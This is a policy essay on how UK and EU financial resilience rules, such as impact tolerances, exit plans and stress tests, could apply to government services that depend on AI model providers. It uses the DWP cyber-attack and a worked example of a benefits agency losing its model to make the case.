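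None of the four companies listed in the FCA's *Critical third parties* is primarily a model provider, and neither is any of the EU's first 19 designated providers. But Google trains some of the leading models, and all four companies on the FCA's list sell access to models alongside their other services. The list doesn't show which of their services count as systemic, so an outsider can't tell from it whether any AI service does.

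There is a good argument for waiting to designate AI providers. If banks use a model mainly for drafting and research, losing it would inconvenience them but not threaten the financial system, and the Treasury would have no legal basis for designating its provider. A bank might also be able to switch models faster than it could move its data to another cloud. The main argument against waiting is that oversight takes time to set up. The Treasury needs about six months to designate a company, which then has a year to hold its first incident exercise with customers, so 18 months could pass between a recommendation and the first exercise even if everything goes to plan. HSF Kramer reports that an independent review for the FCA forecasts that much critical financial infrastructure will run on AI by 2030. If that is right, regulators should be making recommendations well before then.

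For now, the regulators can reach AI companies indirectly. They can ask a designated cloud company about any service it sells to financial firms and that might become systemic through rapid adoption, including access to another company's model. If a systemic service couldn't run without that model, the cloud company would also have to manage the risk of losing it. But the regulators couldn't give the model's maker a binding order, and the arrangement wouldn't cover a bank that bought directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. The regulators would have to rely on the bank's own reports to see that dependence.

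### What oversight has produced so far

The British regime has been running for less than five months. The four companies' first self-assessments were due in October, but only the regulators receive them. The first joint exercises must take place by July 2027, and banks will see self-assessments only after that. European oversight is a year old, and its early work has also been largely out of public view. There is still little public evidence that either regime has made a provider more reliable.

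When the regulators published the British rules, they estimated that the benefits would exceed the costs by £5 million to £62 million a year. They illustrated the cost of a big disruption with estimates for failures at Royal Bank of Scotland in 2012 (£158 million), Tesco's bank in 2016 (£22.7 million) and TSB in 2018 (£387.5 million). Preventing even one bad failure could therefore pay for a lot of oversight. However, each of these failures was at a single bank, so the figures are little help in estimating how often a shared supplier will fail or how many of its failures regulators could prevent.

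The regulators plan to judge the regime partly by whether incidents at designated providers do less harm. It will take years to tell whether they do. If the four companies together averaged one major outage a year and oversight made no difference, there would still be about a one in eight chance of two or fewer outages in five years, which could easily be mistaken for success. The annual reviews should show sooner whether providers are fixing the faults that regulators find, but the regulators have not committed to publishing the reviews.

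## Testing whether a public service survives the loss of its AI provider

Direct oversight of suppliers may take years to show results, but a bank or a government department can find out within days whether it could work without one of them. Financial regulators already have a method for this, which Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, explained in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026). Firms assume that something will eventually break and work out how long customers could go without the service. One plan can therefore cover a fire, a hack or a government order that cuts off an AI model.

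### The method step by step

British banks and insurers go through these steps:

1. Choose the *important business services*, whose failure could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. Paying wages into accounts would qualify, while the database behind it is only a component.
2. Set an impact tolerance for each service. It must include a time limit and can include others, such as the number of customers affected.
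3. Map the people, buildings, technology and suppliers that the service needs.
4. Run scenarios that are severe but plausible.
5. Record every scenario in which the service would exceed its tolerance.
6. Fix the weakness, for example by adding spare capacity or a simpler way to do the work.
7. Repeat all this regularly, and after any big change to the service.

Since March 2025, British rules have required these firms to be able to stay within their tolerances in such scenarios.

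An impact tolerance marks the point at which the harm from an outage becomes unacceptable, even if engineers need longer to restore the system. A recovery target is how quickly they aim to restore it. A department that confuses the two, and sets its tolerance by asking the IT team how long repairs take, could pass every test even if an outage of that length would cause unacceptable harm.

Choosing scenarios also takes judgement. A test is of little use if everything fails at once and no response can help, or if the fault lasts ten minutes and no response is needed. Past events are a good guide to what is plausible, but they go out of date. Bailey wrote that a severe but plausible scenario now has to be more severe, because frontier AI is likely to make cyber-attacks faster and more complex.

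### How long DWP's claimants could wait

The cyber-attack on DWP in November 2026 gives some idea of how long people can do without different parts of a benefits service, although it was not the failure of an AI supplier.

On Thursday 26 November, the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected unusual activity and took several online services offline, which DWP (2026) described as a precaution. Staff got their internal systems back the next day, according to ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) reported that 8.4 million people on universal credit could not reach their online journals, while DWP expected to keep making about 2.5 million payments a day. Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack* reported that universal credit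 came back online on 2 December, six days after the attack, but that online services for pensions and personal independence payment, a disability benefit, were still down.

A single tolerance for all of universal credit would have been little use that week. Someone who needs a payment to buy food can't wait a day for it, so the tolerance for regular payments has to be set in hours. Many claimants could manage without their journals for six days. But self-employed claimants have to report their earnings every month, and if their reporting dates fall evenly across the month, about a fifth of them were due to report during the outage. DWP asked them to come to a jobcentre or had a case manager phone them, according to a minister's written answer to the UK Parliament.

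Harm to new claimants is harder to count because someone who can't apply has no payment due. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* covers backdating new claims and avoiding sanctions (benefit cuts for breaking a condition), as well as missing payments. Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that DWP promised nobody would lose money because of things they couldn't do during the outage. That promise makes a longer outage tolerable for many people, but a person with no savings still has to get by until the backdated money arrives.

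The minister credited "well-rehearsed plans", and the public evidence partly supports this. Most payments seem to have continued and staff found another way to collect earnings, but some claimants reported missed or late money. Staff regained their own systems within about a day, which helped a great deal because jobcentre visits and phone calls would have been much less useful if nobody could open a case file. DWP does not appear to have published tolerances for these services, so outsiders can't tell whether six days was within them.

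### Four kinds of test

Organisations can test a plan in several ways:

| Kind of test | What people do | What it shows best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Managers talk through an invented crisis | Who makes decisions and whom they need to call | Whether the backup works |
| Technical failover test | Engineers switch something off and run the service on its backup | Whether the backup works and how long switching takes | Confusion between organisations |
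| Sector-wide exercise | Many firms and authorities respond to the same event | Where they all count on the same people or supplier | Faults inside one firm |
| Test by simulated attackers | Hired specialists try to break into real systems | Weak defences and slow detection | Losses that need no attacker, such as the withdrawal of a model |

British regulators' CBEST programme simulates attacks on firms' live systems, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *2024 CBEST thematic findings* (2024). American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts this with American regulators' focus on tabletop exercises, and reports that the 2025 British tests still found gaps in basic defences. In the EU, DORA requires the financial firms that supervisors select to undergo a simulated attack at least every three years, though a supervisor can change the interval for a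 particular firm. Firms must also test the systems behind their critical functions every year, usually by simpler means.

A department worried about losing its AI model would learn most from a failover test. A tabletop exercise is cheaper and a sensible place to start, but managers can discuss a backup model without discovering that the department's account with the backup model's provider has expired.

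### What the published exercises found

The Bank of England's stress tests have exposed problems with decisions and coordination as well as with technology. In 2022 the Bank asked providers and users of a retail payments scheme to model a disruption that corrupted data. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page, one lesson was that firms should look for another way to make a missed payment and also plan to reduce the harm it causes, for instance by giving customers credit. A benefits agency could similarly pay advances to people whose claims it can't decide in time. The government's loans to civil servants left without pensions in 2026 served a similar purpose.

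A second test, in 2024, covered an attack on the settlement of financial transactions. FIN, a financial regulation news service, reported that firms modelled the scenario well but did not fully understand the Financial Policy Committee's tolerance for disruption to payments. That tolerance concerns the stability of the whole system, which can be at risk even while each bank is within its own tolerance. A government could have the same problem if a family's benefit payment, tax refund and housing support all arrived four days late in the same week. Each department might record a pass despite the combined effect on the family. The test also found that some complex payment services may have no substitute, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025).

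Larger exercises involve the whole UK financial sector. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24 testing the UK financial sector resilience* (2024) describes an October 2024 exercise in which firms and authorities rehearsed an infrastructure failure severe enough to make the sector shut down completely and restart. In October 2026 they simulated disruption to a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank's current stress test covers a similar scenario, and the Bank plans to publish the findings in summer 2027.

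No British regulator has publicly tested what firms would do if they lost an AI provider. Breeden told MPs in April 2026 that the Bank of England was working AI scenarios into its cyber and operational tests (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026), but the two scenarios an industry group had already published were about attackers using AI. The Bank is also studying "herding", in which AI trading agents react alike and worsen a market fall (*Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, Insurance Journal, 2026). It was considering AI for its next system-wide scenario but had not decided by October (*Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, Claims Journal, 2026).

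Business Quarter reports that authorities planned a December 2026 exercise to practise responding to several simultaneous AI incidents, and that the Bank will add a frontier AI scenario to its 2027 stress test. Both seem to be mainly about cyber-attacks, although the 2027 test could include the loss of a model. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that AI developments are deepening connections between firms through common technologies and providers.

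It is less clear whether any EU authority has run an exercise on AI. The European Central Bank tested 109 banks in 2024, but the scenario was a conventional cyberattack on their databases. All the banks answered questions, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test. Attacks still seem to be the main European concern. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls in December for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

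### The benefits agency loses its model

Suppose two years have passed at the invented benefits agency. A better case summariser has let it cut its caseworkers from 800 to 500. Each closes 40 claims a day with the model and 16 by hand. The agency still receives 20,000 claims a day, but the minister has lowered its tolerance for delayed claims from 60,000 to 36,000.

If the model becomes unavailable, the caseworkers can close only 8,000 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 12,000. The time until it reaches the tolerance is:

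36,000 ÷ (20,000 − 8,000) = 3 working days

An 18-day withdrawal (at least 12 working days) would now leave 144,000 claims waiting, which is four times the tolerance, compared with 86,400 under the old staffing. The better tool has made the agency more fragile, even though its supplier and contract haven't changed.

The agency can prepare in several ways:

| Preparation | Claims closed each day without the usual model | Working days until the tolerance |
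|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 3 |
| 300 more caseworkers | 12,800 | 5 |
| 525 more caseworkers | 16,400 | 10 |
| A tested second model, ready after one day | 8,000 on the first day, then 20,000 | Never reached |
| A tested second model that is 10% slower | 8,000 on the first day, then 18,000 | 13 |
| A second model that still needs three weeks of testing | 8,000 until it is ready | 3 |
| Urgent claims first | 8,000 at most | 3 or slightly less |

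Retaining staff is the most dependable option because they can help with almost any failure, but it is expensive. To get through 12 working days without a model, the agency would need 1,063 caseworkers, more than twice as many as it has. A second model costs far less, but it must be ready by the end of the third day and must not depend on whatever has failed.

Handling urgent claims first changes who waits but does not reduce the backlog. Suppose 6,000 of each day's claims are urgent because the claimants have no other income. If caseworkers take claims at random, about 10,800 urgent ones will be late after three days. Staff can close 8,000 claims a day, so none of the urgent ones will be late if they are handled first. Without the AI model, caseworkers would have to identify the urgent claims themselves. At two minutes a claim, sorting would occupy about 95 caseworkers, and the backlog would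 reach the tolerance in 2.7 days instead of three. A question about other income on the application form would avoid most of that work.

There is good reason to set two tolerances, one for all delayed claims and a much stricter one for urgent claims. If only the first existed, a manager could meet it by closing the easiest claims and leaving the people in most urgent need until last.

### Scenarios that a cloud test leaves out

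Cloud exercises usually involve a supplier trying to repair something it has broken. The agency needs scenarios in which the supplier is working normally or its rivals are overwhelmed.

One exercise could start late on a Friday evening with a message that the provider has withdrawn its model on government orders, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. The organisers would tell only the official on duty and give no date for the model's return. They would measure how long the official takes to reach someone with the authority to switch models, and check whether that person can do it from home. Without a return date, managers would also have to decide on the first day whether to start triage, a decision they might put off during an ordinary outage.

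Silent errors need a different exercise. In a copy of the system, the organisers could make the summariser leave out one type of income in 1% of cases, then measure how long the agency's nightly tests and staff take to detect the omission. At full volume, this fault would affect 200 claims a day. Suppose it took five days to detect and the agency then had to check all 100,000 claims from that period, at five minutes each. The check would occupy all 500 caseworkers for about 2.4 days, during which nearly 48,000 new claims would pile up. The agency would exceed its tolerance even though the model had stayed online. If the agency detected the fault within three days, the check would delay about 29,000 claims, which is within the tolerance.

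A provider might also forbid one use of its model while allowing the rest. If it banned fraud scoring, the agency's summariser and claimant assistant would keep running, and status pages would show no fault. If the agency held every claim until someone could check it, it would add 20,000 delayed claims a day and break the tolerance in less than two days, sooner than if it lost the summariser. If it replaced the scores with random checks, payments would continue but the checks would catch very little fraud. If 100 of the day's claims were fraudulent, investigators checking 400 at random would find two on average. The exercise should therefore test a simple set of rules for choosing which claims to check, and the agency should find out whether its second provider has the same ban.

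The hardest scenario to rehearse is one in which every department switches to the same substitute provider at once. Suppose that provider can then serve only 30% of the agency's caseworkers. Those 150 people can close 6,000 claims a day, and the other 350 can close 5,600 by hand. The backlog would grow by 8,400 claims a day and reach the tolerance in a little over four days, even though the agency had passed its own failover test.

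In November 2025, 38 clearing houses (firms that guarantee trades between buyers and sellers) simulated the collapse of the same customer, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings* (2026). They were able to run their procedures at the same time, but several often needed the same specialists at once, FIN reported. Government departments switching AI models would probably also compete for engineers at the same few integrators.

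An event that disrupts a provider might also disrupt its substitute. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a global Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected governments and police departments as well as OpenAI. A department that plans to replace a model on Microsoft's cloud with one bought directly from OpenAI should include an outage that affects both in its tests.

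### What counts as a pass

If managers agree in a meeting that they would switch to another model, they have shown only that they have a plan. Stronger evidence would include all of the following:

- The backlog stayed within both tolerances for the whole scenario.
- Ordinary staff did the work on an ordinary shift, with a realistic mix of claims.
- The backup worked while engineers blocked the main provider, its cloud host and its sign-in service.
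- Reviewers who had not taken part decided a random sample of 150 claims again and found no errors, which makes an error rate above 2% unlikely.
- The agency cleared the backlog by a date it had set in advance. With enough overtime to close 2,000 extra claims a day, it would need 18 working days to clear 36,000.

A passing result should expire when the agency changes its model, its staffing or the way it uses the tool. An agency that could last five days without its AI provider when it had 800 caseworkers might last only three with 500, even if the software is the same.

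An agency can measure how fast people work without the model for one day and calculate the effect of a longer outage, since no agency will switch off its summariser for 12 days as a test. If caseworkers who have spent two years reading summaries can close only 12 claims a day by hand rather than 16, the agency will reach its tolerance after 2.6 days instead of three. It should repeat the trial over a full week in one office, because people may speed up with practice or slow down as they tire.

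### Why tests can harm or mislead

Tests on live systems can hurt the people the service exists to protect, but the agency can limit that risk by starting small. If 25 caseworkers work without the model for a day, they will close 400 claims instead of 1,000, and the agency can clear the other 600 with overtime. It should keep urgent claims out of the trial and agree in advance who can stop it. It should test faults that make the model give wrong answers only on a copy of the system, so that no real claimant loses money.

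Organisers can also set up a test so that the service passes. They might choose a quiet day, warn the best engineers and end the scenario just before the backlog reaches its limit. Officials have good reason to do this if a failure would embarrass a minister. The Bank's *Thematic findings 2024 Cyber Stress Test* page says its stress tests are voluntary and exploratory, which avoids some of this pressure. This probably makes firms more candid, but it also lets weak firms opt out. For core public functions, taking part should be compulsory, and someone outside the department should choose the date and the scenario. Departments could still share the details of failures privately, as long as an auditor later checks that they fixed them.

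Providers may refuse to take part in a test because it could disrupt other customers or reveal secrets about their systems. For simulated attacks on financial firms, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires a firm's contract for a critical function to oblige the provider to cooperate. It also lets several firms share one test if separate tests might harm the provider's other customers. A government department has no right to a provider's cooperation unless it negotiates one.

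The agency can still do a lot without the provider's permission. Its engineers can block their own connection to the model, which to the agency looks much like a withdrawal. But they can't find out on their own how much spare capacity a second provider would have on a day when ten departments needed it. Unless that provider agrees to a joint test or promises capacity in a contract, the agency should plan for that day as though it had no second model, which leaves it three days.

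## Exit plans, second suppliers and open-weight models

Banks must plan how they would leave an important technology supplier while they still have time to choose another. An *exit plan* is a documented and tested way to leave without interrupting the service. The hypothetical benefits agency could write a similar plan for its AI model, but it could not take the model to a new supplier.

### What finance requires of an exit plan

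Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank must examine its dependence on a supplier before it signs a contract for a critical or important function. It has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already relies on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for other important work. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several suppliers, but it doesn't have to hire a second one.

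The contract must let the bank leave if:

- the supplier seriously breaches the law or the contract
- circumstances change in a way that could affect the service
- the supplier proves weak at managing its technology risks, especially the security and availability of data
- the arrangement prevents the authorities from supervising the bank effectively.

A change in circumstances could plausibly include an AI provider replacing a tested model with a much worse one. The bank would need its own test results to show that the new model was worse.

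A more detailed EU rule, reproduced in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1773 Article 10*, requires a separate exit plan for each contract that supports a critical or important function. The plan must be realistic and its schedule must fit the contract. If a bank needs three weeks to test a substitute but its supplier can withdraw after two, the plan doesn't meet the requirement.

| Part of the plan | What the EU rules require | What the invented agency might write |
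|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Prepare for long interruptions, poor service and an unexpected end to the contract | The model is offline for a day, fails the nightly test claims or is about to be withdrawn |
| Substitute | Identify alternatives and plan the move to them | A named second model that has already passed the same tests |
| Data return | Guarantee access to the data in an easily accessible format, even if the supplier is insolvent | Case summaries, logs and prompts, exported every week |
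| Transition period | Oblige the supplier to keep providing the service while the customer moves | At least nine weeks, enough to test all three tools one after another |
| Tests | Test the plan and review it regularly | One office works on the substitute for a day every quarter |

The transition period helps in a planned exit, but much less in a *stressed exit*, when the customer has to leave because the supplier has failed or withdrawn. An insolvent supplier may have no staff left to run the service, and one ordered by a government to stop can't lawfully continue. Customers of Fable 5 had no transition period in June 2026, and no contract could have given them one.

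British guidance deals with stressed exits more directly. The PRA's *SS2/21* tells banks and insurers to distinguish them from planned exits and treat them as a last resort, for disruption that other continuity measures can't handle. The PRA wants important services to continue within their impact tolerances but lets firms choose how, whether by bringing the work in-house, moving to another supplier or doing something else. Firms should start planning before they sign the contract, define a successful exit in measurable terms and decide who can activate the plan.

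The PRA reviewed insurers' contingency plans in 2019 and listed the good practices it found. Some insurers proposed to act together if a supplier they shared failed. Some also recognised that step-in rights are hard to use when a supplier serves several customers, as AI providers do.

### The EU's right to switch cloud services

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives every customer of a cloud service a right to switch, not only banks. The text on EUR-Lex sets out the steps:

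1. The customer gives notice, which the contract can't require to be longer than two months.
2. The provider has up to 30 days to complete the switch. It must help the customer and keep the service running in the meantime.
3. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider has to explain why within 14 working days of the request, and can take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period once.
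4. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

An ordinary switch can take about three months, and a difficult one about nine. Until 12 January 2027 the provider can charge only what the switch costs it, and after that date it can't charge anything.

This right covers the customer's data and digital assets. Providers can withhold data about the internal workings of their services if releasing it would risk exposing trade secrets, so a customer would almost certainly have to leave a closed model's weights behind. The Act also doesn't stop a provider from withdrawing a model. Because the Act is EU law, a British department would have to negotiate similar terms.

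EU lawmakers may soon weaken the right to switch providers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would exempt some contracts signed by 12 September 2025 from most of the switching rules until those contracts expire, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The two exemptions cover services that the provider has largely adapted to a customer's needs and services from smaller providers. The limits on switching charges would still apply. Two committees of the European Parliament want to delete both exemptions, partly because a provider could relabel an ordinary service as custom-made. The outcome matters particularly to public bodies because they often buy heavily adapted systems.

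None of this is law yet. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). That date now looks doubtful because Parliament has paused its talks after a dispute within its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a 7 December report by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv.

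Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* notes that it is still unclear under the present rules whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand the transfer of its data. If customers can only transfer their data, a department that leaves a three-year contract after one year might have to pay both the old and new suppliers for the remaining two.

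### The American memo on AI lock-in

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to protect themselves against vendor lock-in when they buy AI. Its memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), requires contracts to include terms that keep the cost of switching down. These terms can commit the vendor to sharing its knowledge, making data and models portable, pricing its services transparently, and giving the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract.

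Agencies must also be able to evaluate a system on their own test data, which the vendor shouldn't be able to see. This helps an agency change vendors because it can run the same tests on a competitor's model. The memo encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to restore the old version if the new one falls short.

The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and renewals after that date. It doesn't apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products such as word processors with some AI features. It therefore didn't cover the Pentagon's classified use of Claude. The one-dollar deals of August 2025 predate the cutoff, so agencies probably didn't have to apply the memo to them until renewal.

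Those deals fit badly with the advice in Vought's memo to favour vendors that avoid exclusive discounts and other incentives to concentrate spending on one company. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the low-priced AI agreements with a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered the government in the early 2020s, and warns that such offers are not really free.

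The OECD lists the April memo as active. The budget office issued another AI procurement memo, on bias, in December 2025. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the December memo for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The April memo makes leaving a provider easier but doesn't require an agency to have a substitute ready, so it would have been of limited help to the civilian agencies that removed Claude within hours in February 2026.

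### What has to move with the work

Replacing a model takes much longer than changing its name in the software:

| What the agency has built | Can it move? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Usually, if the agency holds it | A search index built with one model's numerical codes won't work with another's, so engineers have to rebuild it |
| Prompts | Yes, as text | The new model interprets the same instructions differently |
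| Tool connections | Partly | The new model requests a case file in a different format, or at the wrong moment |
| Fine-tuning (extra training on the agency's examples) | The examples move, but the trained model usually doesn't | The agency has to pay for the training again and check the result |
| Evaluation sets | Yes, if the agency owns them | The old scores say nothing about the new model |
| Security approvals | Rarely in full | A new company handles claimants' data, so officials have to review it |
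| Staff habits | No | Caseworkers keep looking for the old model's mistakes and miss the new ones |

Security approval can be the slowest step in switching AI systems, and engineers can't speed it up. Vought's memo requires an official to authorise an AI system before an agency uses it. An agency that waits until an emergency to request approval could have a working substitute that it isn't allowed to use.

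Staff habits are easy to overlook when an agency switches models. Caseworkers who have learned that the old summariser often gets dates wrong will check the dates. The new one may get dates right but leave out a partner's income, which caseworkers have not learned to check. The agency should therefore show them examples of the new model's errors before the switch.

### How prompts and agents behave on a new model

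Prompts can fail without producing an error message. *PromptBridge* (2025) found that a prompt written for one model often does substantially worse on a second model than a prompt tuned for that second model. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and the accuracy of one small model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points. A format's performance on one model correlated only weakly with its performance on another.

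Current models are probably much less sensitive to punctuation, but the wording of instructions still matters. Anthropic lowered the quality of Claude Code with a single instruction to be brief, even though it had made the underlying model. A department's prompt may contain dozens of instructions, many added to correct particular faults in the old model. On a new model, some of these will be unnecessary and a few may do harm.

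Agents, which carry out a series of steps with software tools, are harder to move because their errors accumulate. If an agent handles a claim in ten steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about 90% of claims without a mistake. If a new model lowers the success rate for each step to 97%, that figure falls to about 74%. An engineer testing each step separately might accept a two-point drop, so the agency should test whole claims from start to finish.

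A new model can also improve a service, as better models did for GOV.UK Chat. But in a stressed exit, claims pile up while the agency finds out whether the new model has made the service better or worse.

### Retirement as a forced migration

Even if neither a government nor a supplier failure forces the agency to change models, it will eventually have to, because providers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its published policy to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Amazon promised at least six months' notice for models on Bedrock, the service that supplies the models for Work Hub and GOV.UK Chat. Providers can change these policies, so a department should write the notice period into its contract. It should also check that the period applies when a single version is retired, because a clause about ending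 the contract may not cover that.

If the invented agency's only test team needs three weeks per tool, testing all three tools would take nine weeks, a few days longer than the 60-day notice period. Six months' notice would leave plenty of time. At the same rate, a department with ten tools and one test team would need 30 weeks, which is longer than either notice period.

These moves can also come quickly. In October 2025, GOV.UK Chat was running on a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic had committed to keep only until May 2026, a year after its release. A service that changes models every year or so can use each change to rehearse leaving its provider. When the team tests the provider's next model, it can run a competitor's model on the same claims. Most of the work is in preparing the tests and judging the answers, so adding one more model takes fairly little extra work.

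### Why escrow does little for a closed model

In *source-code escrow*, a neutral party holds a copy of a supplier's software and releases it to the customer if the supplier fails. The *PRA SS2/21 Compliance Guide* from Escode, which sells this service, describes a verified deposit of source code and other critical material. The PRA mentions escrow as a temporary measure that could keep a service running after an exit.

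Escrow works best for ordinary software that a customer can run on its own computers. It would suit the application the agency's integrator built, unless the agency already owned the code, prompts and test claims.

A closed model's source code is of little use without its weights. For escrow to work, the provider would have to deposit the weights and update the deposit with every new version, and the agency would need the machines, staff and licence to run them. Without reserved machines, the agency might receive the weights on the first day of an outage and still be looking for computing capacity when its three days ran out.

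Model weights held in escrow would also attract thieves, which gives providers a good reason to refuse to deposit them. Escrow agreements usually release material when a supplier becomes insolvent or abandons its product. If Washington ordered a provider to cut off foreigners, the order would probably also stop the weights from being released to a foreign agency. An agreement that lets the cloud host keep running the model after an insolvency would be more useful.

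### Four fallbacks for the benefits agency

As before, the agency receives 20,000 claims a day and can tolerate up to 36,000 delayed claims. Each of its 500 caseworkers closes 40 claims a day with the summariser, or 16 by hand. The costs below are illustrative and cover only the summariser. They are based on £45,000 a year for a caseworker, £75,000 a year for an engineer and 10p a claim for the model.

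Every day the agency sends 5% of its claims through a closed model from a second provider, which costs £25,000 a year. It also pays £175,000 to reserve enough capacity for all its claims and employs four engineers to maintain the second set of prompts and tests, bringing the total to £500,000. Daily use shows that the account, prompts and approvals still work, and gives some caseworkers experience of the second model's mistakes.

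A government that runs an open-weight model on four of its own servers, including one spare, would spend £900,000 a year. The servers cost £300,000 each, which comes to £300,000 a year for all four when spread over four years. Power, space and repairs add £150,000 a year, and six engineers add £450,000.

A simpler, conventional program copies income, dates and household details from the application form onto one page. It can't read letters or medical reports, so caseworkers still have to open most files. Three engineers maintain it for £225,000 a year.

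When caseworkers process claims manually, they read the whole file. To keep up their skills, each works without the model for one day a quarter. As a result, the agency closes 48,000 fewer claims a year, about the annual output of five or six caseworkers, at a cost of roughly £245,000.

| Fallback | Cost a year | Time to start | Claims closed a day | Working days until the tolerance | Failures it doesn't cover |
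|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second closed model | £500,000 | One hour | 18,000 (10% fewer) | 17 | A shared cloud host, an order that covers both providers |
| Open-weight model | £900,000 | One hour | 17,500 (12.5% fewer) | Almost 14 | A fire or power cut at the state data centre |
| Simpler software | £225,000 | Minutes | 11,000 (45% fewer) | 4 | Loss of the agency's own systems |
| Manual work, present staff | £245,000 | Same day | 8,000 (60% fewer) | 3 | Loss of the case files, any long outage |
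| Manual work, 563 more caseworkers | £25.3 million | Same day | 17,000 (15% fewer) | 12 | Loss of the case files |

The assumed speeds matter more than the costs. If the open-weight model made caseworkers 25% slower instead of 12.5%, the agency would reach its tolerance in about a week. With a weak model, staff could also close 17,500 claims a day but get more of them wrong, so the agency should set a minimum accuracy below which it would use the simpler software.

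Once an agency has downloaded an open-weight model, no provider can retire it, change it or switch it off, as they can with a closed model. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and most of them come from Chinese companies. A gap of months is small for a benefits office, because public services rarely run on the newest model. The model behind GOV.UK Chat, for example, was about five months old when DSIT published its record. The country of origin could be a bigger obstacle, because a department that won't use a Chinese model, even on its own machines, may have to accept a weaker one.

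*Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the UK's Department for Business and Trade ran open models inside its own secure data platform. A trial with 15 users had no critical problems. Cost was one of the biggest challenges because the models need expensive processors, so the department shared the processors between teams. Self-hosting protected the department from a model provider's withdrawal, but the platform ran on AWS, so the department was still exposed to an Amazon outage.

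Sharing machines also creates a risk. Ten departments could split the cost of one standby system, but if they all used the same closed model, they would all need the standby on the same day if that model became unavailable. The standby would have to be large enough for the most urgent work of all ten, and the departments would have to agree in advance whose work comes first.

No single fallback covers everything, but combining several need not be expensive. The second closed model, the simpler software and the quarterly practice together cost £970,000 a year. The agency once needed 1,250 caseworkers to handle the same number of claims and now saves £33.75 million a year on their pay. This protection would use about 3% of that saving.

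### The case for one supplier

Using a second supplier adds expense, work and risk. The agency may lose a discount for buying everything from one company, and a fifth off its £500,000 model bill would be worth £100,000. Officials have to review the security of both companies, and attackers can target either company's systems to get claimants' data. Whenever the benefit rules change, engineers have to update and test the prompts for both models. The software that switches between the models can also fail, which might stop the service even when the main model is working.

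A small team also benefits from knowing one model thoroughly. After two years with it, the team knows which questions the model gets wrong and how to correct it. If the team has to split its time between two models, it may run both badly. If the second model is clearly weaker, using it every day also gives some claimants worse summaries.

The financial rules allow for these arguments. DORA requires banks to weigh the costs of alternatives, and the PRA says no single combination of cloud backups suits every firm. The PRA may expect a large bank that moves its core systems to the cloud to choose one of the most resilient options, while a smaller firm could choose something simpler.

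Whether a standby is worth its cost to the benefits agency depends largely on how the agency values a late payment. An 18-day withdrawal would leave 144,000 claims waiting without a standby and about 25,400 with the second closed model as the standby. Clearing the additional 118,600 claims on overtime, at about £7.70 each, would cost £0.9 million. The standby costs £600,000 a year, including the lost discount, so savings on overtime alone would cover it only if such a withdrawal happened at least once every year and a half. If the agency also counts £50 of harm for each late claim, the loss rises to £6.8 million, and the standby is worth its cost if such a withdrawal happens at least once every 11 years.

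One supplier is the better choice for most tools that only assist staff. If a press office loses its drafting tool for 18 days, staff write their own drafts and no one misses a rent payment as a result. A single supplier is also reasonable for a service that can run on simpler software for longer than any plausible outage, or whose staff still do much of the work by hand.

A standby model is poor value if it runs on the same cloud host as the main model and that host causes much of the main model's downtime. The agency should move the standby to another host, or spend the money on simpler software and more practice working without the model.

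## Applying the financial rules to AI providers in government

The hypothetical benefits agency can buy a standby model without anyone's permission. But it can't tell whether nine other departments are relying on the same standby, and it can't make a model provider explain an outage. Financial regulators have powers to address both problems. The government could copy some of these powers by instructing departments, but others would need new contract terms or an Act of Parliament.

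### The rules one by one

| Rule | What finance has | What UK government has now | What copying it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract register | EU firms list their technology contracts, and UK firms start reporting suppliers in March 2027 | No central record of AI models | A decision |
| Designation test | A threat to the financial system (UK), or numerical thresholds and other criteria (EU) | None for suppliers to departments | A decision to list companies, a law to bind them |
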